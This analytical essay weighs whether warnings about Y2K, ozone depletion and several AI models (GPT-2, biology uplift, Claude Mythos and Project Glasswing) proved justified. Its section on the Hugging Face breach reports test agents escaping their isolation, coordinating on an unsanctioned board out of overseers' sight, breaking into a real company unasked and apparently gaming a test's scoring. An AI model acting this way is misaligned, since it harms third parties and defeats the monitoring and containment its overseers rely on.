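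The most frightening Y2K scenarios centred on chips failing inside machinery, and this part of the warning was a false alarm. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts projected that 2–3% of these chips would fail. The Senate committee reports that tests at the end of 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001%. Thomas cites a figure of about 7 billion such systems in 1996, so the earlier rate would mean 140 to 210 million failures and the later one about 70,000. Repairs can't explain much of this gap, because nobody replaced well over a hundred million chips in a year.

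Thomas accepts that people exaggerated the threat, partly to sell equipment and partly to get others to act. Umpleby describes a manager of a large British project who privately expected small effects but didn't tell his superiors, because he needed their commitment. That may have helped his project, but the people paying for it didn't hear the best available estimate of the danger.

Congressman Stephen Horn thought the behaviour of private companies proved the money was well spent. Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reports his argument that boards of directors would never have allowed companies to squander hundreds of millions of dollars. Quiggin explains that they might have, because a manager who skipped the repairs risked blame and lawsuits if anything broke, while a manager who overspent could credit the repairs if nothing did. A company could therefore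 sensibly pay for repairs that reduced its legal risk, even if they did little for its computers.

Quiggin says that most of the money was wasted, but he doesn't calculate a share, and neither do Thomas or the Senate committee. The sceptics' comparison with Italy gives a crude estimate of the share that was justified. If the United States had spent only Italy's $97 per telephone line, it would have spent about $17 billion, or 17% of the $100 billion it actually spent. This estimate assumes that all of Italy's spending was useful and that telephone lines are a fair basis for comparison. It is probably too low, because Americans paid to develop tools that Italians later used, and American systems were more complex and interconnected.

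The Senate committee judged that all of the effort was justified given what people knew in 1998 and early 1999, which is a different question from whether the repairs prevented the predicted harm. Suppose a recession would have cost the country $500 billion. Spending $100 billion to prevent it would have been worthwhile if the repairs cut its probability by at least 20 percentage points. Someone as uncertain as Bennett was in June 1998 could reasonably have chosen to spend the money. By late 1999, the case for doing so was much weaker because there had been so few serious failures and chip tests had gone so well.

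Some of the money also bought things companies would have needed anyway. The Commerce Department thought some of the spending merely brought forward equipment purchases, and many organisations drew up their first accurate list of the computers they owned. ephektikoi reports that Anthony Finkelstein, a computer scientist who considered the danger wildly exaggerated, still thought most organisations that spent heavily had been right to do so, because their systems were in poor order. These benefits make the programme less wasteful, but they aren't evidence that it prevented a disaster.

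The evidence therefore supports repairing important systems whose errors would be dangerous or hard to notice, and correcting widely used software once at its source, but not checking every chip and office computer. Nobody recorded how much was spent on each kind of work, so there is no reliable way to estimate what percentage of the spending was justified.

In *Y2K*, a look back after 25 years, Quiggin finds almost no serious peer-reviewed research on whether the danger justified the response. Official evaluations added little evidence. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars on Y2K and published a 17-page report that didn't compare costs with benefits. In a survey of 1,750 computing professionals and consumers in 2000, 63% thought Y2K had been mostly hype. Quiggin finds that hardly anyone has changed their mind since.

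### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. Most of it is in the stratosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer and damage crops. CFCs are so stable that they survive long enough to drift up there. Strong ultraviolet light then breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms (Cl), which destroy ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

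ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, and a loose oxygen atom then frees the chlorine to react again. One chlorine atom can therefore destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Over Antarctica, clouds that form in the extreme winter cold convert inactive chlorine compounds into forms that sunlight activates in spring. A related set of reactions then destroys ozone very quickly, which is why the hole appears there each year.

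The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the original warning about ozone loss in 1974, before anyone had seen an ozone hole. Scientists first described one over Antarctica in 1985, as Deutschlandfunk's *Ozonloch über der Antarktis so klein wie selten* (2026) recounts. In 1987, research aircraft flew into the hole and found that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide rose, so scientists by then had a mechanism as well as a measured loss.

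Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and every country has since ratified it, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The original treaty required a cut of only about half in the main CFCs, but governments agreed in the early 1990s to phase them out.

### Simulating the world without the treaty

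Every country joined the ozone treaty, and all countries share the same atmosphere, so researchers can't compare protected countries with unprotected ones. Instead, they use "world avoided" simulations to calculate what would have happened without the controls.

Paul Newman, an atmospheric scientist then at NASA, and colleagues published a leading simulation of this kind in 2009. Their model calculated chemistry, heating and winds together, so ozone loss could change the air's temperature and circulation, which could in turn change the ozone. They assumed that nobody ever regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and production grew by 3% a year. In the simulation, the world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980.

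The second figure, a loss of 67%, would leave a global average of about 100 Dobson units, the standard measure of the amount of ozone overhead. The average is now about 300. Scientists define the ozone hole as the area where the amount drops below 220 (Kovac, 2026, *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*). Newman and colleagues found that the ultraviolet radiation that causes sunburn would more than double in summer at northern mid-latitudes by 2060. In the 2050s, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics would fall almost to zero, because the air there would become cold enough for the kind of reactions that now occur over Antarctica.

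In 2021, Paul Young and colleagues examined how plants would have fared without the treaty. They linked simulations of ozone and climate to a model of how vegetation and soil store carbon, and tried a range of assumptions about how badly ultraviolet light stunts plant growth. They estimated that without the treaty, plants and soils would hold 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of this century. The extra carbon dioxide in the air could have warmed the planet by 0.5 to 1.0°C, on top of the warming that CFCs cause as greenhouse gases.

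The range is wide because researchers know much less about how whole forests respond to intense ultraviolet light than about how chlorine reacts with ozone. The finding on ozone loss is therefore more secure than the estimate of the effect on the climate through plants, which is reasonable but depends on more assumptions.

The result also depends heavily on the 3% growth rate, at which production doubles about every 23 years and increases tenfold in 78. Even without the treaty, people would probably have cut production if skin cancers had kept multiplying for decades. The simulations show what would have happened if nobody had responded, so 67% is probably too high an estimate of the difference this treaty made.

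Slower growth in CFC production would have delayed the damage but not removed the danger. The main CFCs remain in the air for decades or longer, so chlorine would have kept accumulating even if production had stopped growing in the 1980s. A sceptic can fairly question the date by which two-thirds of the ozone would have been lost, but would have to dispute the chemistry to doubt that unrestricted production would have caused serious loss.

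The evidence that the treaty, rather than national bans or cheaper substitutes, caused the phase-out is weaker than the evidence that ending CFC production protected the ozone layer. Some governments had restricted CFCs in spray cans before 1987, and companies might eventually have abandoned some CFCs without a treaty. But a company had little reason to switch while its foreign competitors could keep selling the cheaper chemical, and the treaty removed that obstacle. The treaty is probably the main reason the phase-out happened so quickly.

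Researchers have to use models to estimate what ozone levels would have been without the treaty, but they can test those models against real measurements. *State of the Climate in 2025* (2026) plots measured ozone beside results from a group of chemistry-climate models. If the models failed to reproduce the measured trend, there would be less reason to trust their estimates for a world without the treaty.

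### A recovery that people can measure

The treaty did not prevent all of the harm. The ozone hole still opens every year because chemicals released decades ago are still in the air. WMO reports that the excess of these chemicals over Antarctica, compared with the level before the hole appeared, has fallen by about a third since its peak around 2000.

The latest full United Nations assessment, from 2022, projects that if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. NOAA, the American atmospheric agency, lists the next one for 31 December 2026.

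The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the recovery. The 2025 hole was unusually small, with a maximum ozone shortfall of 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million tons for 1990–2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade and the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring (The Pulse of NH, 2026). The cause was the weather, as an unusually large polar vortex, a ring of strong winds that traps cold air over the pole, prolonged the loss.

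The 2026 ozone hole reached 10.5 million square miles. Newman estimated that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger under the same weather if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their 2000 peak. By that estimate, the fall in these chemicals since 2000 made the hole about 9–16% smaller. The world-avoided simulations show a much larger effect, partly because they assume that production kept growing, while Newman's estimate assumes only that the chemicals stayed at their peak. His estimate also depends much less on guesses about how industry would have behaved.

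In 2022 the American conservative commentator Matt Walsh pointed out that people no longer talk about the ozone hole or acid rain, and suggested that neither had ever been worth worrying about. The lack of public discussion is bad evidence for this, because people stop talking about a problem when governments agree on a solution as well as when it turns out to be imaginary. Scientists still measure the ozone hole every year and publish the results. Walsh's argument doesn't explain why ozone fell while chlorine rose, or why the loss began to ease after countries stopped making CFCs.

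### Why one case is easier to prove

The evidence on the two warnings differs in the following ways.

| | Ozone | Y2K |
|---|---|---|
| Harm before the main response | Scientists had measured a growing hole | Engineers had seen scattered failures and failed tests |
| Cause | One chemical process, which laboratories and aircraft could check | The same kind of fault in millions of different programs |
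| Harm without the response | Models based on chemistry, plus a guess about future production | Guesses about how many systems would fail and how well people would cope |
| Evidence afterwards | Decades of public measurements | Incomplete reports, mostly from a few weeks |
| Records of the response | Figures for the production of a small group of chemicals | Private repairs in companies all over the world |

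The biggest advantage of the ozone case is that scientists had measured ozone loss before the treaty. These measurements were direct evidence of the danger, and scientists could track the same quantity as governments strengthened the rules. The Y2K date change happened only once, after most organisations had finished their repairs. Little went wrong, but nobody could repeat the night with the old software to see what would have happened without the repairs.

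The mechanism linking the response to the harm matters just as much. Fewer CFCs mean less chlorine, and less chlorine means less ozone loss. Scientists can measure CFCs, chlorine and ozone separately, so they don't have to infer the reduction in ozone loss from the fact that the worst didn't happen. With Y2K, engineers could show that a repair corrected a date, but a faulty date would have caused the feared harm only if it stopped a machine, the staff failed to work around it, and the failure spread to other companies. Thomas acknowledges that systems turned out to be less tightly connected than people had feared.

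Those steps also depended on human behaviour, which is harder to model than the reaction between chlorine and ozone. Power station staff, for example, can call in a colleague, read a dial or switch to manual control. Most of the dispute over Y2K is about how well people would have improvised, and more information about two-digit dates can't resolve it.

Y2K was in one respect easier to test than ozone depletion, because anyone could set a computer's clock forward, while nobody can run a second atmosphere with more CFCs in it. *Y2K*, a LessWrong post that recommends the episode as a model for AI alignment, suggests these tests as one possible reason for the success, because they let people see what would happen to their own systems if they did nothing. A reader who replied to the post thought this must have been the decisive reason.

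Investigators could have used the test to evaluate the repairs as well as to plan them. In 2000, they could have chosen several thousand repaired systems at random, run copies of the old software with the date set to 1 January, and asked the owners how long each failure would have taken to fix. This would have missed failures that spread between companies, but given a fair estimate of the rest for a tiny fraction of the cost of the repairs. Instead, the Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, and companies later discarded the old software.

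## Were AI warnings heeded, wrong or early? GPT-2, biology and Claude Mythos

Warnings about AI should be easier to check afterwards than warnings about Y2K. Companies discarded the software that could have settled the argument about Y2K, but AI developers tend to keep their old models, and some of those models are public. Some time has now passed since three AI warnings, made in 2019 about machine-written text, in 2025 about biological weapons and in 2026 about hacking. The 2019 warning is the easiest to judge because the developer eventually removed the safeguard and everyone could see what happened next.

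### GPT-2 and the fear of fake text

GPT-2 was a language model, a program that continues text by predicting the next word. OpenAI announced it in February 2019, published a small version and held back the full one because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It worried that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

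OpenAI warned that people might misuse GPT-2 and said it wanted time to find out how. Press coverage spread a stronger claim, that the model was "too dangerous to release", and people now remember the warning that way. OpenAI gave no date, probability or estimate of how much fake text to expect, so its warning was modest but hard to disprove.

As a safeguard, OpenAI released the model in stages, from smallest to largest. It published a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns during training) in February, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August, while holding back the full model of about 1.5 billion. Meanwhile, four research organisations studied how people might misuse the full model and whether software could detect text it had written.

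Findings six months later gave some support to the warning about GPT-2. In research from Cornell University, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen which samples some readers saw, as a propagandist would, so the 72% figure reflects GPT-2's performance with human help.

Detectors identified machine-written text with accuracy in the low to mid 90s percent, but OpenAI thought they would need 99.9% to 99.99%. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 of a million posts are machine-written. A detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds of post catches 950 of them, but it also flags 49,950 posts that people wrote, so 98% of the posts it flags are human-written. At 99.99% accuracy, it catches nearly all the machine-written posts and wrongly flags only about 100 others.

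The safeguard was already weakening by August, when more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. Later that month, two Brown University graduates published their own full-size version. In November, OpenAI released the full model and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

GPT-2 is more informative than GPT-6.1 Astra, which was shelved and never released to the public, because anyone has been able to download the full GPT-2 since November 2019 and run it without filters or monitoring. If the staged release had been preventing a surge of fake articles, the surge should have started soon after the full release, and it didn't. The nine-month delay may have prevented some misuse, and it gave researchers time to work on detectors, but it does very little to explain why no surge occurred.

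OpenAI's own research suggests that software can't reliably recognise machine-written text. If so, a few thousand spam messages written with GPT-2 could easily have gone unnoticed, which makes "no strong evidence of misuse" weaker evidence than it sounds. But it is hard to believe nobody would have noticed a campaign large enough to swamp a social network.

The warning about GPT-2 was therefore mostly a false alarm, though the wider worry about language models was early. People have since used much more capable models to write spam, phishing messages and propaganda. In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had disrupted five covert influence campaigns that used its models, and said the campaigns didn't appear to have gained much of an audience from using them. The misuse that OpenAI described in 2019 did happen, but years later, with better models and with less effect than many people had feared.

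In March 2025, OpenAI described its treatment of GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led policy research at the company, objected that this rewrote history. He conceded that "Ex post, it prob. would have been OK" to release the model at once, but said this did not make it responsible to do so given what was known in 2019. He also pointed out that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared its lessons at each step, the approach the company now says it prefers.

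Brundage was defending his own decision, but his distinction is correct. In February 2019 nobody had seen what the public would do with a model that wrote several coherent paragraphs, and a small chance of serious misuse would have justified making researchers wait nine months for the largest version. But this argument applies only to the first such decision. By the November release, OpenAI had evidence from three smaller versions, and it would have needed a better reason than uncertainty to withhold a similar model again.

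### Could a chatbot help a novice make a biological weapon?

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks. The company treated it as having "High" capability in biology under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities. A model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it chose the rating as a precaution and did "not have definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do this.

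The rating reflected uncertainty and was not a prediction of an attack, so the absence of one doesn't make it a failed forecast. To show that the rating was mistaken, a critic would need evidence available in July 2025 that the model clearly couldn't help a novice.

OpenAI added safeguards because of the High rating. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, used automated monitors to check conversations about biology, and threatened to ban users who tried to get round these protections.

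No biological catastrophe followed, but that is almost useless as evidence because such attacks are so rare. If, to use invented figures, a serious biological attack happened on average once in 20 years and an unprotected AI model doubled that rate, the chance of a year without an attack would fall only from about 95% to about 90%. It would take decades without an attack to learn much, and the models would have changed many times by then.

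A randomised trial is far more informative, and Hong and colleagues published one in February 2026. They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that stood in for the skills a dangerous project would require. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, while the other had only the internet. The trial ran from June to August 2025, so OpenAI chose its rating before anyone knew the result.

In the AI group, four of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference isn't statistically significant and, if anything, is the opposite of what you'd expect if the warning were right.

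With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A standard calculation from these counts gives a range for the effect on the success rate, from a fall of about nine percentage points to a rise of about six. A rise of six points would nearly double the success rate and would matter a great deal if thousands of people were trying. A trial would have needed more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

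Results on individual tasks were more favourable to the AI models. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The range around that estimate was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could also have made success less likely. The most reasonable conclusion is that the models of mid-2025 gave novices a little help at most, and that practical laboratory skill remained a serious obstacle for nearly everyone.

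The trial's implications for safeguards depend on whether the models' biological filters were active. If they were, a poor result for the AI group might mean that the filters blocked useful answers, and an unprotected model might have helped more. If the filters were off, the same result would be evidence against the danger, at least for novices. The completion rates alone can't show which explanation is right, but adding a third group that used the same models with the opposite filter setting would.

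By June 2026 the warning had changed. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model hadn't reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

Hong and colleagues' result can't refute that claim, because they studied novices using models about a year older. A well-resourced group could hire people with the practical skills the novices lacked, and might benefit more from advice on planning or on why an experiment failed. But the trial doesn't support the claim either. When an expert warns about novices and a trial then finds that models help them little, sceptics can fairly ask what result would count against the expert's next warning, about professionals. A trial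 with trained scientists and harmless stand-in tasks could provide an answer.

The best explanation for ChatGPT agent is that novices using it posed little danger, although OpenAI had good reason not to assume so. The filters may also have prevented some harm, but nobody has shown that they did. The claim about well-resourced groups is still unresolved. It rests largely on the developer's own assessment, and so few of these groups exist that we would expect to see no attacks even if the claim were true.

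### Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model had already found thousands of flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities", and warned that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread.

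Anthropic made the warning more specific on 22 May. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) predicts that if a company releases a similarly capable model without strong safeguards, it will soon become "dramatically cheaper and easier" for almost anyone to exploit flawed software. The condition is clear, but the forecast would have been easier to check with a date instead of "soon" and a figure instead of "dramatically".

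Anthropic responded to the danger by keeping the model from the public and giving about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* lists Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft among them. Restricting access keeps the model away from attackers immediately, but it only helps until somebody else builds a similar one. Patching takes longer, but it protects against every model because it removes the flaws they would find.

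By October Anthropic had loosened the restrictions but not removed them. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes three levels of access for vetted users, with the fewest limits for a small group testing systems such as power grids. The general public could use other strong Claude models, with restrictions on cyber work.

### Was it too early to call the fears overstated?

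On 20 May, six weeks after the announcement, the Reuters journalist AJ Vicens reported that early fears of Mythos turbocharging hacking were "looking overstated". At that point only vetted organisations had the model, so criminals couldn't use it. There had been no wave of Mythos attacks, but people who believed the warnings would have predicted that as well as people who doubted them.

But Vicens's sources had better reasons for their doubts. One researcher with early access said people had been using AI "for months if not years" to find more bugs than they could handle. If older, publicly available models could already find plenty of serious flaws, keeping Mythos from criminals would protect people less than Anthropic implied.

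The same researcher also said that Mythos found more flaws than earlier models did, and with weaker instructions. This partly supports Anthropic's warning that almost anyone would be able to exploit software. A model that needs less skilful direction is more useful to an amateur, even if an expert could get similar results from an older one.

Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, made a different objection. She told Reuters that adversaries had become very good without AI, that ransomware attacks were taking less than an hour, and that most threats didn't rely on AI at all. Criminals who already break in with stolen passwords gain little from a tool that finds obscure programming errors. AI could still increase the number of attacks if a shortage of skilled hackers limits them, but easier hacking would matter much less if the limit is the difficulty of collecting and laundering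 ransoms. We can't tell from Kaiser's observation which limit matters more.

On 11 May Google announced that it had detected a major cybercrime group using AI to find a previously unknown flaw and planning to exploit it on a large scale, the first known case of its kind. This was a near miss of roughly the type Anthropic had described. The model may not have been Mythos, so the incident supports the warning about AI hacking in general but weakens the case that restricting one company's model was enough to prevent it.

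Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, went further than Vicens. It called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move", echoing the sceptics' argument about commercial motives, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. That denial is too sweeping, because Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, and the comparison doesn't cover rival companies' models, but publicity can't easily explain a tenfold difference.

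Schneier's complaint about secrecy is stronger. In its May update, Anthropic gave totals and a few examples, and asked readers to wait for the details until most users had installed the patches. The delay was sensible because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's word during the months when governments and banks were deciding how worried to be.

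### What the 217 recorded fixes count

The harshest assessment came in November from VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings, but Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 of them as fixed, or about one in 175. If Glasswing fixed so few flaws, it is unlikely to have prevented a disaster.

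Both figures are accurate, but they measure different things. The 37,966 findings are possible flaws that Claude models flagged in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. People had checked only a minority of them. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) also gives a higher count of repairs, 629, which includes patches not yet marked "fixed" in the ledger.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sets of figures and pointed out a larger omission. When a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly repairs it, the repair doesn't appear on the dashboard or in the ledger. Mozilla's 271 repairs in one version of Firefox already exceed VulnCheck's total for the whole project, so 217 can't be a count of everything Glasswing fixed. (Cornelißen runs a smaller AI scanning service, so neither critic is a disinterested party.)

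In October Anthropic published results from a survey of some of its partners. CNA reports that these partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds that the survey covered 33 organisations and that more than 9,300 patches had come out so far.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
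| 37,966 | Possible flaws that Claude models flagged in open-source software | Anthropic |
| 6,009 | Flaws that outside firms confirmed, of 6,376 they checked | Anthropic |
| 5,087 | Flaws reported to the software's maintainers | Anthropic |
| 629 | Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | Anthropic |
| 217 | Entries marked as fixed in the public ledger | VulnCheck |
| More than 9,300 | Patches released, including those by surveyed partners | Punto Informatico |

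The last figure is about 43 times VulnCheck's, but outsiders can't check it because partners reported most of it to Anthropic privately. It is only about 7% of the roughly 135,000 flaws that the partners and Anthropic had verified, though the true share repaired may be higher because one patch can repair several flaws. VulnCheck was therefore wrong about the scale of the repairs, but right that far more flaws had been found than repaired.

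VulnCheck also argued that repairs had stalled, since the ledger gained only 15 fixed entries between early September and early November, while Anthropic's total count of findings grew by nearly 12,000. But the dashboard shows that repairs continued. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 421 patched flaws on it in September, and by November there were 629. Most of the roughly 200 newly patched flaws didn't appear as fixed in the ledger. Garrity, who wrote both of VulnCheck's reports, had noticed the mismatch and took it as a sign of careless bookkeeping, which is a fair criticism, particularly of a company asking the public to trust its totals.

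Claude's severity ratings are better evidence of overstatement. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed by September, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers may play down faults in their own work, but the outside firms that Anthropic hired also lowered many ratings. By May, those firms and Anthropic had assessed 1,752 flaws that Claude had rated critical or high, and they agreed with that rating for 62.4% of them. An announcement of "thousands" of severe flaws based on Claude's own ratings would therefore need to reduce its count by a third or more.

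Volunteers also spent time on invalid reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low in severity. Anthropic's figure of 94.2% valid findings doesn't contradict this, because it covers only findings that the outside firms had reviewed, and it counts as valid both duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

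### Patching can't explain much of the calm

Because most of the flaws remained open, patching is unlikely to be the main reason why attackers hadn't exploited them. Suppose that an attacker can break into a company through any one of k flaws, and that engineers have repaired each of them with probability p. The company is safe from this attacker only if they have repaired all of them, which has a chance of

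pᵏ.

If engineers repaired 7% of all flaws and attackers would have used three, the chance that all three were repaired is about 0.03%. Even if engineers had repaired 90% of all flaws, the chance would be only 73%. This calculation is too pessimistic if engineers repaired the most dangerous flaws first, or if an attacker needs several flaws together. But anyone who credits patching with most of the quiet would still have to show that the few thousand repairs included nearly all the flaws attackers would have used.

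A patch also protects only those who install it. Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* cites a study in which companies had fully fixed just 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting last year. A patch can increase the danger for those who haven't installed it, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Jim Reavis, head of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, told TechTarget that a released patch gives an attacker "a complete blueprint" for an exploit.

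A very rough estimate is that the patches have prevented attackers from exploiting about 21 to 42 flaws. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that about 95,000 flaws had entered the public catalogue by November, and that the American cybersecurity agency had added 217 to its list of exploited flaws. (The match with VulnCheck's 217 is a coincidence.) At that rate of 0.23%, attackers would have exploited about 21 of the flaws fixed by the 9,300 patches, if each patch fixed one ordinary flaw. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, and that rate would give about 42.

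Preventing twenty to forty exploited flaws is useful, since a single one can affect thousands of companies, but it is nowhere near the catastrophe that governments feared in April. However, both rates come from a year in which few criminals could use a model like Mythos, and the warning was that such a model would raise them. If it raised them tenfold, the same patches would have prevented several hundred exploited flaws. The estimate therefore can't show whether the warning was right, and a sceptic and a believer could agree on the number of patches but still disagree by a factor of ten about their value.

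VulnCheck treats the two exploited flaws as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. They are weak evidence for this, because attackers had little chance to use flaws that defenders found first and repaired. Unrepaired flaws are a better test, because they resemble the non-adopters in a comparison of safeguards. In November the dashboard listed nearly 4,500 reports to maintainers with no recorded patch, though some of the reports were mistaken. If criminals could find these flaws easily and wanted to, more of them should have turned up in attacks.

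So far, there is no sign that criminals have exploited the unrepaired flaws in large numbers. This could be because access to the model is restricted or because, as Kaiser points out, criminals have easier ways in. If restricted access is the reason, attacks on these flaws should rise once criminals can run a comparable model without filters, but little should change if they don't need such flaws.

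Restriction protects people for a limited time, and that time may be running out. Anthropic says that different models increasingly find the same flaws. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that the company will therefore give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw, starting in January 2027. Anthropic was still holding back serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier. Rediscovery makes the danger more believable, because if another defender's model can find a flaw, an attacker's model might find it too. It also reduces the credit due to Glasswing, since somebody else might have found and repaired the same flaws anyway. Garrity identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

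It would also be wrong to call the rest of 2026 uneventful. According to Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026), the number of reported flaws was up 114% on the whole of 2025 and exploits were up 70%. Exploits per reported flaw therefore fell by about a fifth, while the total rose. The falling rate will look like progress to defenders, but the harm to companies depends on the total. These figures don't show how many of the extra exploits involved AI, and a 70% rise is still well short of a world where almost anyone can break into anything.

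The warning about Mythos was partly right, partly exaggerated and largely untested. Mozilla's results and the growing number of patches show that the model could find real flaws, but Claude rated their severity too high. Restricting access probably prevented some attacks, though it is hard to separate that effect from criminals not needing the model. Patching has made a modest difference so far. Anthropic's central forecast was about a similarly capable model released without strong safeguards, so events under restricted access couldn't test it. Vicens's sources may turn out to be right, but they couldn't have known that in May.

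### What the Hugging Face breach adds

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, three months after Anthropic's warning. The attack was investigated by METR, the evaluator that later gained access to Anthropic's systems. METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to METR to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring system worked.

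In the Hugging Face breach, AI agents broke into a real company's live systems. Tests had left reasonable doubt that AI hacking skills would work outside a simulation. AISI, for example, tested GPT-5.5 on simulated networks with no defenders. The breach supports Anthropic's claim that AI models had become capable of serious attacks, even though a competitor's agents carried it out.

The breach is much weaker evidence for the forecast about criminals. No criminal directed the agents, and few criminals could afford to run hundreds of advanced agents at once. OpenAI also says the safeguards on its public products would have stopped the attack. If so, the breach shows what unprotected models can do inside a developer's own test, but not what a member of the public could do with the protected version.

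The breach also exposed a danger that restricted access doesn't address. Anthropic had warned about the consequences if dangerous abilities spread to people who would misuse them, and Glasswing was designed to keep the tool away from those people. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested by the company that built them, and nobody had asked them to attack. Preventing this kind of harm takes secure test environments and close monitoring during tests.

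Investigators could still use the breach to learn about Glasswing. Anthropic's ledger contains a hash for each finding the company has reported or plans to report. If the agents used flaws in open-source software, OpenAI and Hugging Face could check whether Anthropic had listed any of them before 11 July. A match would be direct evidence that a faster repair might have blocked a real attack. If the agents got in through stolen passwords or badly configured servers, even perfect patching would have made no difference.

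## Does a warning that comes to nothing cost the warner trust?

Gary Marcus fears that people who hear too many premature warnings about AI will stop listening. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, in which people trust warnings less, or respond to them less, after earlier ones seemed false. Researchers have looked for it mainly in weather forecasting, and their results conflict.

Tornado warnings suit the purpose because nobody can prevent a tornado. If people shelter and no tornado comes, the sheltering can't be the reason, so the warning was a false alarm in the strict sense. Studies of tornado warnings therefore show how people react to non-events when nobody can claim to have prevented anything. Forecasters measure their record with the false-alarm ratio,

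false alarms / (false alarms + correct warnings),

which is about 75% for American tornado warnings.

### False alarms in the laboratory

In the classic experiments, described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers that they were about to receive an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again. They showed less fear the second time. Breznitz also varied the pace of the warnings and the probability of the threat, and tried to restore credibility by explaining why an alarm had been false. But fear is only a rough measure of trust, since the volunteers may also have been calmer because they had got used to the laboratory.

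*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) studied decisions instead. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the full results for 354 students, who each played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so the cheapest policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

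Most of the students got nightly advice from a computer program. The program recommended salt at a different threshold for each group, so some groups saw many more false alarms than others. The temperature fell to freezing on 18 of the 60 nights.

| Chance of freezing at which the program advised salt | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
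| 20% | 29 of 45 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

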